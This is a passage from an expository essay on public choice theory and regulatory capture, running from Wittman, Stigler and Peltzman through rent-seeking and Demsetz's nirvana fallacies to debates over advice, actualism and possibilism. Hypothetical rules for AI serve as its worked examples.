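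In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), Donald Wittman answers that political competition discourages such deals. A challenger who wants an incumbent's seat has a reason to expose a policy that takes $200 million from consumers to give firms $100 million. Voters don't have to study the details, because they can rely on a party's reputation or on rival lobbies, and discount what people with a stake in the policy tell them. Uninformed people also aren't necessarily biased, since someone who doesn't know what an import restriction costs might overestimate it. And a few hundred legislators can strike bargains that would be impossible among millions of citizens. In Wittman's view, democracies fail no more readily than markets, and economists who think otherwise have assumed that voters are fools or that politicians face no competition.

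One problem with this reply is that elections bundle issues together. As Stigler pointed out, a candidate can't win just by combining everyone who opposes oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, because the people who benefit from each will work much harder than the people who pay for it. Voters' errors also cancel out only if they point in different directions, and Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that their errors about economics tend to point the same way. Wittman's argument seems strongest for conspicuous policies, which challengers can attack in a sentence, and weakest for obscure clauses in long trade bills.

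But the simple version of Olson's story also doesn't fit some of the history. American industries tried and failed to stop the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labor laws of the 1930s, and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s.

### Capture

Industries that fail to prevent regulation may still win over the regulator, and sometimes they ask to be regulated. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with him, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it in the article. His argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private company has. An industry can use this power to obtain cash, keep out new competitors,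 hamper substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

Firms often prefer protection from competition to cash subsidies. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, though half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry as much. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

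Stigler also looked for the railways' influence on weight limits for trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. This difference seems unrelated to wear on the roads. Across the 48 states, he found looser weight limits on four-wheel trucks where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances (and so were less threatened by trucks), and where more of the roads had a good surface. The effects of farming and rail distance look like interest-group politics, but a conscientious highway engineer would also recommend looser limits where the roads were better.

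Stigler's study of occupational licensing was weaker. He tried to explain when states began licensing 11 occupations, using each one's size and concentration in cities, but more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. He acknowledged that the results were not robust. An essay on ProMarket calls his empirical work crude and notes that historians and political scientists had described similar behavior years before.

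Even in Stigler's account, an industry doesn't get a perfect cartel. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. Outsiders also have a say. For instance, communities served by an unprofitable railway line can often delay its closure.

Sam Peltzman made room for these other interests in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator sets a price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price pleases the industry and annoys its customers. In a simple version, support equals *kπ* + *S*, where *π* is profit, *S* is what buyers gain over and above the price they pay, and *k* is the political weight of a dollar of profit relative to a dollar for buyers. In the earlier market for an AI service, where each unit costs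 20 to supply and a monopolist charges 60, the regulator chooses

*p* = (120*k* − 100) / (2*k* − 1)

When *k* is 1, profit and buyers' gains count equally and the price is 20, as under competition. The price rises to 40 when *k* is 1.5 and to 52 when *k* is 3. It reaches the monopoly price only in the limit, where buyers' gains have no weight.

The example shows that capture does not prove harm. Each unit of the service also did 30 of damage to outsiders, so the planner wanted a price of 50. A regulator who ignored the damage and gave profit 2.5 times the weight of buyers' gains would also choose 50. The match would be luck, but it means we can't tell from a regulator's motives alone whether its decisions improve on the market.

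Peltzman came to think that capture theory explains what agencies do better than why governments create or abolish them. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues 2022), he describes working in 1971 on a White House plan to let railways and truckers compete. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the planners that truckers and their union had frightened too many members, and the plan died. In 1975 Ford, by then president, made deregulation a priority, and within five years every item on the 1971 agenda was law.

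The truckers still had an incentive to resist. Reason's *Camelot Will Not Return* similarly argues that the people who would lose from privatisation are a concentrated group and will fight it. In Peltzman's view, the difference was that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and bankrupt railways were costing Congress billions. An adviser who judged the 1971 plan by its expected political outcome would have correctly predicted its defeat, but would have been wrong to assume it was permanent.

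In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often only because a rule suits the industry. They want scholars to explain what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the move. The Texas truck limit looks like a good candidate for capture by this standard, but a low weight limit in a state with bad roads does not, even if the railways welcomed it.

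Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no agency or a completely new one. Under weak capture, the agency favours the industry but still does more good than harm, so abolishing it would be a mistake. Where an industry has used its influence to weaken a rule, abolishing the rule would only move policy further in the direction the industry wanted.

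### The cost of competing for favours

Seeking a privilege can waste society's resources before the privilege takes effect. Economists used to treat a monopolist's profit as a transfer from buyers, with no net loss. In 1967 Tullock objected that if firms can obtain such profits through politics, they will spend money trying. The lawyers and executives they employ could have been doing something useful instead. Anne Krueger named this rent-seeking in 1974, using import licences as her main example. She estimated that in India in 1964, the privileges created by these licences and other government controls were worth about 7% of national income.

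Tullock later modelled the competition as a lottery in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Each firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If *n* identical firms compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

So two firms use up half the prize, and five use up 80% of it.

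Suppose the prize is a monopoly over the AI service, worth 1,600 in profit. With no tax in that market, society gained 1,200 under monopoly and 800 under competition, because the monopolist's high price prevented a lot of misuse. But if two firms first spend a total of 800 competing for the monopoly, society is left with only 400. If five firms compete, they spend 1,280, and society ends up slightly worse off than if the service didn't exist. A planner model that simply puts a monopolist in the market leaves out this spending, so it would rank monopoly above competition.

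Not all of the spending is waste, because a bribe only transfers money and lobbyists sometimes give legislators true and useful information.

Gary Becker had a more fundamental reply in *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). Suppose an industry could get 100 from either of two policies, one costing everyone else 110 and the other 200. The industry doesn't care which it gets, but everyone else will fight harder against the more expensive one, so the cheaper one is more likely to pass. And if a policy corrects a real market failure, its winners gain more than its losers lose, so they can push harder. Becker concluded that competition among pressure groups tends to favour efficient policies.

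The tendency depends on the groups being similarly good at applying pressure. Consumers in Olson's example stand to lose twice as much as the firms stand to gain, but they still don't organise. The less wasteful policy also has to suit the people asking for it, and cash didn't suit the oil refiners. Becker gives a good reason to expect less waste than a reader of Stigler might predict, but not to expect none.

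### Bootleggers and Baptists

Campaigns for regulation often bring together people who want different things from it. Bruce Yandle's standard example, which he retells in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, is a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argues that regulation is especially durable when it has both kinds of supporter.

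The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers have money to offer. Both groups want the shops closed, but the Baptists also want the police to pursue illegal sellers, which the bootleggers oppose. A ban with no money for enforcement would therefore be a sign that the bootleggers had shaped it.

We can infer much less from the mere presence of bootleggers. A factory that has already installed filters may lobby for clean-air rules because they would hurt its rivals, and the rules could still make the air cleaner. Yandle applies his theory to AI companies that ask for licensing, but showing that a company would profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule would fail there either.

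### Failures inside public bodies

Lobbies aren't the only source of trouble. In *A Theory of Nonmarket Failure* (1979), Charles Wolf set out a list of government failures to match the economists' list of market failures:

- **Costs without a market test.** An agency lives on taxes rather than sales, so it can keep spending after its work has stopped being worth the money.
- **Private goals.** Without profits to measure success, officials may aim for a larger budget, the latest equipment or control over information. Wolf called these "internalities".
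- **Side effects.** Public action can impose costs that nobody planned, often in another agency's territory.
- **Unequal power.** Public programmes put some people in charge of others and give them favours to hand out.

Demsetz's favorite example of a cost imposed by government was military conscription, which lets taxpayers avoid paying the full cost of an army and makes conscripts bear the rest. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he found it incredible that so many economists could see an externality in smoke but not in conscription.

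Most of the government failures Wolf lists also occur in the private sector, where managers expand their budgets and staff for their own sake and firms' actions have side effects. His list is therefore useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a critic still has to show that a problem is worse in the agency than in the company. Wolf himself described the choice between markets and governments as one between imperfect alternatives.

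### From market failure to intervention

If governments can fail in all these ways, a market failure is not enough to justify regulation, as Pigou had warned. But one of the expert commissions he offered as a solution, the American body that regulated interstate railways, was itself criticised for favouring the railways. By 1971, according to Stigler, such complaints had become a cliché.

Ronald Coase developed Pigou's warning into a method. His 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* is famous for the Coase theorem, which holds that a polluter and its victims would reach an efficient deal without a tax if bargaining cost nothing. But *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) notes that Coase devoted about two-thirds of the article to comparing institutions in a world where coordination is costly. According to INET's *Swimming Against the Current*, he wanted to show that the theory behind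 corrective taxes failed on its own assumptions. He never meant to recommend bargaining as a cure-all. The tax is unnecessary if bargaining costs nothing, and if bargaining is costly, administering the tax probably is too.

Coase was blunter in 1964. He called the general influence of thinking about an optimal system "pernicious", because it distracted economists from asking how the alternatives would work in practice, though he admitted that it could suggest improvements and might go far towards a solution. He wrote that people choose among "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". The decision is usually something like whether to reorganise an agency or amend a clause in a statute, and a formula for the best possible tax is little help with that.

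Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, described three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which argued that private firms spend too little on research and that the best allocation would require the government, or another body not run for profit, to pay for it. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, discusses Demsetz's reply in its sympathetic account, *The Essential UCLA School of Economics*.

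Demsetz called one fallacy "the grass is always greener". Arrow had found a flaw in private research and recommended public funding, but studying the market can't tell you how well a government would choose projects. The Fraser Institute compares this to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other. (Arrow did discuss some problems with public funding at the end of his paper. Demsetz's complaint was that they didn't change his verdict on the market.)

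The fallacy of the free lunch is ignoring what a remedy costs. Arrow observed that inventors can't buy insurance against every risk, and counted this against the market. Demsetz replied that some insurance may be missing because it would cost more to provide than it is worth. If a contract would save an inventor 10 but cost 15 to write and enforce, it is efficient not to write it. It is efficient for mining companies to leave some iron ore in the ground for the same reason.

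Demsetz used the name "people could be different" for the fallacy of blaming an institution for human nature. For example, insured people take less care, so insurers don't cover everything. The problem would vanish if people were as careful with insurance as without it, but they wouldn't become more careful if a government took over the insurance. Demsetz added that officials dislike risk too, especially the risk of losing an election.

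The free-lunch argument is powerful, but it can be taken too far. A forum post called *Fake Explanations in Modern Science* takes it to the conclusion that nothing is ever inefficient, because anything that looks like waste must reflect a constraint the observer has missed. That reasoning would excuse governments as well as markets. The oil import quotas would count as efficient, because they survived only as long as organising consumers against them would have cost more than each consumer stood to gain. The argument is useful only if we allow that some available change might be worth its cost, and then look for one.

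The "people could be different" argument also has a limit, because the same people can do different things in different institutions. A government, unlike a private insurer, can require everyone to buy insurance. That prevents low-risk customers from dropping out and leaving only expensive ones behind, though it does nothing to make people more careful. Judging whether the benefits of compulsion outweigh its drawbacks requires the kind of comparison Demsetz asked for.

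Demsetz didn't always compare the costs of the alternatives himself. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), he used the history of fur hunting among indigenous people in Canada to try to explain why societies adopt private property. When anyone may hunt anywhere, each hunter has too little reason to leave animals for others. Demsetz argued that hunters would find it very expensive to agree on limits and police them, so private ownership was better. Daniel Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), objects that Demsetz examined the cost of only one solution. Demsetz assumed that shared limits would need everyone's consent, which made them look expensive, but didn't estimate the cost of dividing the land among private owners. Cole claims only that Demsetz hadn't done enough to show that private property was the right answer, not that it was the wrong one.

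Cole prefers the example of Neil Komesar, a legal scholar who applied the same test to courts. Richard Epstein, a critic of government, had proposed that judges order compensation for landowners much more often when regulation reduces the value of their land. In doing so, he compared a real legislature with an ideal court. Komesar replied that the proposal would require an enormous expansion of the judiciary, and that most landowners might be better off putting up with flawed legislatures.

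### Evidence about both institutions

Public-choice scholars often prefer markets, partly because of their values. In a 1983 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan reasons that if people value voluntary exchange and dislike coercion, they should want to replace coercion with exchange, as long as this is feasible and not too expensive. Someone who doesn't dislike coercion needn't accept this conclusion, and anyone who does still has to check what the replacement would cost.

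Econlib's *The Other Kind of Romance in Politics* warns admirers of public choice that doing away with politics altogether is also a romantic fantasy. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a paper listed by the Mercatus Center, relates an institution's efficiency less to whether it is a regulator, a court or a private arrangement than to features such as how centralised it is and whether anyone can contest its decisions. If so, asking whether to rely on government or the market is too crude to settle whether a particular rule is worth having.

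If the legislature might either pass a weak tax on the AI service that raises welfare from 800 to 1,050 or botch the tax and lower welfare to 600, proposing it raises expected welfare when the chance of the weak version is above about 44%. Knowing that lobbies distort legislation isn't enough to tell whether that chance is 30% or 60%. To estimate it, an analyst would want to know who would lose from the tax, how easily they could organise, and whether officials could measure the damage. The figure of 800 for welfare without the tax also needs checking, since developers might restrain themselves more than assumed, or do more damage.

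The evidence also has to come from similar conditions. Pigou refused to draw conclusions about peacetime regulation from Britain's economic controls in the First World War, whether they had worked well or badly. Officials had improvised them in a hurry to get munitions and food ahead of almost every other aim, and he thought their record was very weak evidence of how a permanent commission would perform.

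## What an adviser may treat as fixed

Suppose an analyst concludes from this kind of evidence that the weak tax has a 30% chance of passing and the botched one 70%. The estimate rests on a theory of what legislators, lobbies and officials will do. If the theory covers everyone with influence, it also covers the person who asked for the analyst's advice, and it's hard to see what the advice could change.

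### The determinacy paradox

Economists ran into this problem when they began to model lobbying. In *DUP Activities and Economic Theory*, Bhagwati, Brecher and Srinivasan (1984) studied "directly unproductive profit-seeking", which includes the rent-seeking that Tullock and Krueger described. When a government has set a tariff for reasons outside the model and people compete for the revenue, an economist can still advise the government to lower the tariff. But when lobbying determines the tariff itself, its level follows from the lobbies' resources and the politicians' incentives, much as the price of bread follows from supply and demand. The model then leaves the government no open choice for an economist to advise on.

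In *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997) describe the determinacy paradox. Economists traditionally advised a "puppet government", which adopts whatever policy the economist shows to be best. But if they model the government as a group of self-interested people, those people's interests already determine its policy, so advising it to cut tariffs is pointless.

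O'Flaherty and Bhagwati's main example is a model of budget deficits by Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina. In the model, the current majority of voters borrows to pay for what it wants now, because a later majority with different tastes may have to repay the debt. Before finding out which side they were on, everyone would have preferred a balanced-budget rule, but once a majority is in power, it always wants too large a deficit. An economist can calculate what a balanced-budget amendment would do, but nobody in the model has both the power and the wish to pass one. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati compare such calculations to speculating about whether dinosaurs would have discovered calculus if the meteorite had missed.

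They reject four solutions. One is for economists to ignore political science, but then economists would keep recommending policies without knowing why nobody adopts them. Economists had known since at least 1959 that peak-hour tolls on the Hudson River crossings could make New Yorkers much better off, but nearly forty years later they had little idea what was preventing the tolls from being adopted.

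Advisers could also follow Buchanan and advise the people who write constitutions. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reply that this only replaces one group assumed to do whatever the adviser says with another. New Jersey's constitution has a section on bingo games for senior citizens, which suggests that ordinary politics influences constitution writers too.

When a model allows several outcomes, it leaves out whatever determines which one occurs, and it doesn't follow that an economist's advice can do so. Some economists find room for advice in such models because a nudge from the government might select the best outcome. But by that reasoning, an economist could choose the tie of the president of General Motors, since a theory of wages is compatible with his wearing a red one or a blue one. Building small models doesn't help either, since the deficit model is small and still leaves nobody to advise.

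O'Flaherty and Bhagwati draw their own solution from everyday decisions. A social scientist with a perfect model of their department could predict whether they will drink orange juice before milk at breakfast. They still have to decide, and they can't consult the prediction, because to predict their own decision they must already have made it. The same goes for deciding what to write in a paper or tell a minister. People should therefore treat their own actions, including the advice they give, as exogenous, meaning as inputs that the model doesn't explain.

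This makes advice possible, but not always useful. The adviser also has to know something the recipient doesn't, and both have to want roughly the same thing. Giving directions to a visiting friend meets both conditions. American economists advising Saddam Hussein on the price of wheat would not have met the second. Since many governments don't share economists' goals, O'Flaherty and Bhagwati suggest advising citizens, as Marx and Keynes did. Citizens know less economics than officials, and most economists claim to judge policies by their effects on the public.

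This may be too optimistic about citizens, since the consumers in Olson's example have as little reason to listen to an economist as to join a campaign. But advice can reach the public without most people seeking it out. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati cite research on the Vietnam War in which policy elites changed their minds, news coverage changed with them, and mass opinion followed.

In *Economists as Advisers to Politicians and to Society*, Dixit (1997) also thinks that economists can go on advising politicians. He argues that one person's breakfast has a negligible effect on the market, whereas many political players are big enough for their actions to make a difference. He also points out that a game reaches its equilibrium only if all the players choose their equilibrium strategies, so analysing the game doesn't remove their choices. He adds that advisers have to include the political process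 in their reasoning.

The point about size doesn't resolve the paradox, because powerful people can be as predictable as anyone else. The point about equilibrium is better, and it is close to O'Flaherty and Bhagwati's own solution. Even in a perfectly predictable world, a minister still has to work out what to do, and someone who understands the consequences can help. The two sides mostly disagree about how often politicians will want the help that economists want to give.

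Basu (1997) argues in *On Misunderstanding Government* that advisers have had so little impact because they treat government as outside the economy. Blinder (2024), an economist who has worked in policymaking, writes that politicians use economists as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support, not for illumination". But he also credits the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, with shaping the details of many policies, even though it makes no policy decisions and almost never proposes anything new. An adviser may therefore have more influence over an exemption or a funding formula than over whether to regulate at all.

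### Whose choice is open

An analyst who uses a forecast as a baseline has to leave at least one choice open and say whose choice it is. In the first worked example, losses were 100 without an AI rule, 50 if the rule passed as drafted and 115 if it passed in its weakened form. If the rule has a 20% chance of passing as drafted and otherwise passes in weakened form, the expected loss from proposing it is 102, so a campaigner should not propose it.

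But suppose the 20% is the chance that one committee chair will insist on the original text, and that the text passes if she does. She doesn't have to accept the 20% as given, since she can insist and get a loss of 50. If her adviser told her to drop the rule because committee chairs usually give in, he would be treating her decision as somebody else's. He can still treat the rest of the forecast as fixed, including what the lobbies, the courts and the other legislators will do.

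The adviser also can't derive a goal from the forecast. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati point out that if politicians set policy the way cooks set the price of chapatis, the politicians' goals have no more ethical significance than the cooks'. To call one result better than another, the adviser needs a standard from elsewhere, such as the planner's welfare function. So even an adviser who judges rules only by their likely political results still needs part of the planner problem.

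### Professor Procrastinate

The chair's case is harder if she could insist on the original text but isn't going to. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty using an example from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone else will write a less good one. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. Nothing prevents him from writing it, and Baker describes his problem in *Knowing Yourself* as a vice and not a compulsion.

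Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to accept, because people ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over their lives, and he can accept and then write. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than accepting. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), which credits the original version of the case to Holly Smith in 1978, notes that the two sides can agree about everything he is able to do. They disagree about which of those things count as options when we decide what he ought to do.

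Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Procrastinate ought to decline the review, but also that he ought to accept and write it. They avoid a contradiction by making each "ought" relative to a set of options. If the options are just accepting and declining, he ought to decline. If they are complete courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing wrong by accepting and writing the review, because it would then no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, and his duty to decline would disappear.

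This solution requires giving up the seemingly obvious principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. It may also leave Procrastinate unsure what to tell the editor.

### A legislature that would widen its own rule

A legislature could face the professor's problem when considering a narrow rule that requires developers of the most capable AI systems to report serious accidents. It could pass the rule and leave it alone, but if it passes the rule, it will later expand it into a licensing requirement for every AI system, including harmless ones. The hypothetical total losses, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

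| Course of action | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Pass the narrow rule and keep it narrow | 70 |
| Pass nothing | 100 |
| Pass the narrow rule and later widen it | 130 |

Possibilists would tell the legislature to pass the rule, and actualists would tell it to pass nothing. Possibilists would give the same advice even if widening the rule led to a loss of 1,000 instead of 130, because the legislature could still keep the rule narrow. The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can predictably lead to the worst outcome available.

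Possibilists usually reply that the legislature also has a conditional duty. It ought to pass the rule and keep it narrow, but if it isn't going to keep it narrow, it ought to pass nothing. This makes possibilism less alarming, and it also means that anyone sure the rule will grow has to act on the same advice an actualist would give.

Some possibilists separate what people ought to do from what others should advise them to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Fred Feldman's example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. Similarly, a possibilist economist could believe that the legislature ought to pass the narrow rule and still advise against it.

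A client who realises that an adviser picks statements for their effects has good reason to stop listening. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati also doubt that reverse psychology works on governments. If American economists told Saddam Hussein to raise the price of wheat, they write, he would ignore them rather than lower it. An adviser can avoid the problem by stating the condition openly: "Pass this only if you are going to keep it narrow."

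Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people for their own bad behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, even though he could refrain from killing anyone. Actualists have to say that, of his options today, he ought to kill the one.

Baker gives a less grisly case. During an emergency at a power plant, Sarah could save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is afraid of spiders, but not so afraid that she couldn't hold the lever. If she tries, she will give up and run, and everyone else will die. If she sounds the alarm and runs at once, half of them will live. It would be strange for her to justify the deaths of the other half by saying that otherwise she would have let everybody die. A legislature makes a similar excuse when it refuses to pass a modest safety rule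 by saying that it would later abuse the rule. Refusing may limit the damage, but the legislature is still to blame for the rest.

Baker thinks that both views have absurd consequences because ordinary morality contains three principles that conflict in these cases:

- If a situation will lead you to do wrong, you have a decisive moral reason to avoid it, provided you sacrifice nothing more important.
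- If you have a decisive moral reason to do something, doing it is right.
- An act that would otherwise be wrong doesn't become right because you would freely do something worse instead.

Possibilists have to deny the first, and actualists have to deny the third. In *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, Timmerman (2019) also finds both views implausible and argues for a hybrid.

### What a present decision can secure

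Securitists, who take a position between the two, treat as fixed only what a person can't control now. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman explain that a course of action is securable if the person could form an intention now that would lead them to carry it out. Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review if resolving today to write it would lead him to do so, and otherwise he ought to decline.

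This raises the question of whether the legislature can do anything now to keep the rule narrow later. Suppose the chance of widening is 70%, so that the expected loss from passing the rule is 112. A clause that repeals the rule after five years unless the legislature renews it might cut that chance to 40%, while adding 3 to the loss whether or not the rule is widened. The expected loss would then be 97, which is lower than the loss from passing nothing. An adviser who considered only the bill as written would miss this option.

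Possibilists can easily overlook such precautions. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Andy could give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will do so only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy. Possibilists have to allow him to spend tonight playing video games instead, because he could still give the money. By the same reasoning, a legislature that can leave the rule alone doesn't seem to need a repeal clause.

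Securitists also warn against holding one decision fixed while advising on another that the same person is making at the same time. Holly Smith's example is a driver behind a slow truck in a tunnel. It would be best for her to stay in her lane and not accelerate, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, and given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate to disrupt traffic less. If she follows both recommendations, she will accelerate in her lane and hit the truck. Two teams drafting parts of one bill could make this mistake if each treated the other's current draft as fixed.

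Critics of securitism object that people can still escape a duty by having such bad characters that no present intention would make them fulfil it.

### The legislator, the campaigner and the voter

Advice about the narrow rule also depends on who receives it. A legislator who will have the deciding vote on whether to widen the rule, for example, shouldn't treat that vote as something she can only predict. If she can trust herself to vote against widening it, she should support the narrow rule now and cast that vote later. If she can't, she should look for something like the repeal clause before she supports the rule.

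Few legislators are in that position. Most have one vote among hundreds and may lose their seats before the issue returns. Other people will largely decide what the later legislature does, so these legislators have to forecast it.

This can leave nobody responsible for the failure. In *Utopophobia* (2020), the political philosopher David Estlund describes a patient who will die unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound. Both doctors plan to go golfing whatever the other does. Operating without stitching would only make the death more painful. Neither doctor can help by turning up alone, yet together they could have saved the patient. Legislators can be in the same position if each correctly predicts that the others would widen the rule. An adviser to the whole chamber can reasonably tell it to pass the rule and stop there, but an adviser to a single member can't tell her to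 act as if her colleagues had agreed.

A campaigner outside the legislature also has to forecast the later steps. Possibilists and actualists largely agree on this, because possibilists ask people to assume the best only of themselves. If the chance of widening is *w*, the expected loss from the narrow rule is 70 + 60*w*, which is less than 100 when *w* is below 50%. A campaigner who puts *w* at 40% should push for the rule, and one who puts it at 70% should oppose it or demand the repeal clause. These two campaigners disagree about how likely widening is, which is a political question that more moral philosophy won't settle.

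The campaigner may have later choices of her own, such as whether to stay on and fight the widening. She should treat those as open, but only to the extent that she has influence. If her opposition would lower *w* from 55% to 45%, a promise to herself to keep campaigning could make the rule worth supporting. If she knows she always moves on to a new cause after a victory, she faces a small version of Procrastinate's problem.

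An individual voter has even less control. Suppose her vote in a referendum on the narrow rule has a one in a million chance of being decisive. If the chance of widening is 70%, passing the rule raises expected losses by $12 billion, so voting for it costs society $12,000 on average. The small chance of being decisive reduces the expected effect of her vote but doesn't change which way she should vote. If she shares the campaigner's forecast, she should take the same side.

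Advice to millions of voters is different because together they can change what the legislature does later. A newspaper columnist could sensibly write, "Support the narrow rule, and vote out anyone who tries to widen it." If enough readers followed both parts, the rule would stay narrow. But a reader who expects the others to follow only the first part has a reason to vote against the rule.

### Unwillingness and inability

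Political philosophers have a similar argument about feasibility. Demanding what people cannot do is pointless, but it's less clear whether we should drop a demand because people won't meet it. Estlund argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that being unwilling to do something doesn't cancel a duty to do it. He counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up.

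David Estlund imagines a selfish man asking whether his selfishness excuses him from behaving better. It doesn't, and the excuse gets no better when other people share it, even if the whole human race does. A theory of justice can therefore be correct even if nobody will ever live up to it.

Estlund doesn't conclude that governments should design institutions for saints. He discusses an economy proposed by Joseph Carens, in which taxes make everyone's income equal and people work as hard as they would if they kept their earnings. Justice may require us to build this economy and then work hard in it, but building it would be foolish if we knew that people would slack off, as in Procrastinate's case. On Estlund's view, we can blame the legislature for widening the narrow rule, but a campaigner who expects the widening still has no reason to support the rule.

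A public-choice scholar might reply that "won't" and "can't" are hard to separate in politics. Each legislator may be able to resist the lobbies, but if those who resist tend to lose their seats, the legislature will fill up with members who give in. Every member could then pass Estlund's test of ability while the legislature kept producing the same bad laws. This doesn't excuse the members who give in, but changing how legislators win and keep their seats is more likely to work than demanding that they behave better.

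Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), questions whether we need a picture of perfect justice. He wants people to compare the states of society they could actually bring about. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Picking the option most similar to the ideal can also go wrong. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. The theorem of the second best makes a similar point about markets. People who campaigned to abolish slavery didn't have to agree on what a perfectly just world would look like.

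Sen's method suits the choice between the narrow rule and no rule, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are attainable. A legislator who controls the later vote can keep a narrow rule narrow, while everyone else can perhaps only hope it stays that way.

Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), explains when an ideal could help and why it often doesn't. He imagines possible societies as a landscape in which height represents justice and societies with similar institutions lie close together. If the landscape is a single smooth mountain, we can reach the top by walking uphill, even without knowing where it is, so Sen's comparisons are enough. If there are many peaks, walking uphill may leave us on a low one. Reaching the highest might require going down first, and knowing where it is would help.

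We understand societies like our own much better than very different ones, so the more an ideal differs from our society, the less we can trust our estimate of how good it would be. People who always pursue the ideal may therefore have to pass up improvements closer to the present, which they could be fairly sure of, for one they barely understand.

Suppose the present system scores 50 and a nearby reform would bring it to 60. A distant ideal would score 100 if our theory of it is right and 40 if it's wrong. We would need to be more than one-third confident in the theory to prefer the ideal to the reform, even if the transition did no harm. If the transition meant years at a score of 30, we would need to be more confident.

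An adviser who holds out for the separate tax on every sector in Acemoglu and Lensman's planner model of AI could lose the chance of a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, which is much easier to enact. But the ban might also make the tax harder to enact later, for instance if it created an industry of exempted firms that lobbied to keep the ban. Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that economists often go wrong by ignoring how a policy changes future politics.

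## Models that include politics in the evaluation

An adviser can accept that point and still use the planner's welfare function. The adviser then treats politics as a constraint, like the limited supply of workers and chips, and looks for the policy that leads to the highest welfare once people with power have reacted to it. Economists have built several such models, which differ mainly in whose reaction they include, such as that of a later legislature, the officials who enforce a rule, or the party in office.

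### Today's policy and tomorrow's power

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economics versus Politics* (2013) uses a two-period model. In the first period, the government has a "window of policy opportunity", when lobbies and electoral calculations don't completely determine what it does, so an economist's advice could make a difference. In the second, politics determines everything. The model avoids the determinacy paradox by leaving the first-period choice open.

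Today's policy, *x*₁, makes some groups richer or better organised and weakens others, so it changes the distribution of power, *p*₂ = *π*(*x*₁). The distribution of power then determines tomorrow's policy, *x*₂ = *ξ*(*p*₂). Here *π* and *ξ* stand for whatever rules link policy to power and power to policy. The aim is still total welfare over both periods, *W*₁(*x*₁) + *W*₂(*x*₂).

An economist who ignored the connection would choose the policy that maximises today's welfare, where *W*₁′ = 0. But the best policy has to satisfy

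*W*₁′(*x*₁) + *W*₂′(*x*₂) × *ξ′*(*p*₂) × *π′*(*x*₁) = 0

The second term is the political effect of changing today's policy slightly. It is the product of how much power shifts, how much tomorrow's policy responds to that shift, and how much that response affects welfare. If any of the three is zero, the usual advice is right.

Acemoglu and Robinson list three reasons economists give for leaving politics out, and each can be read as a claim about this term. Some economists, like Wittman, think competition pushes politicians towards good policies. Tomorrow's policy would then be close to the best one, and a small shift in power would do little harm. Others treat politics as random interference, which would make tomorrow's policy unrelated to today's. A third group believes that good economics is good politics, so fixing a market failure also improves future policy. If they're right, the political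 effect is a reason for bolder reform.

### How far to take a reform

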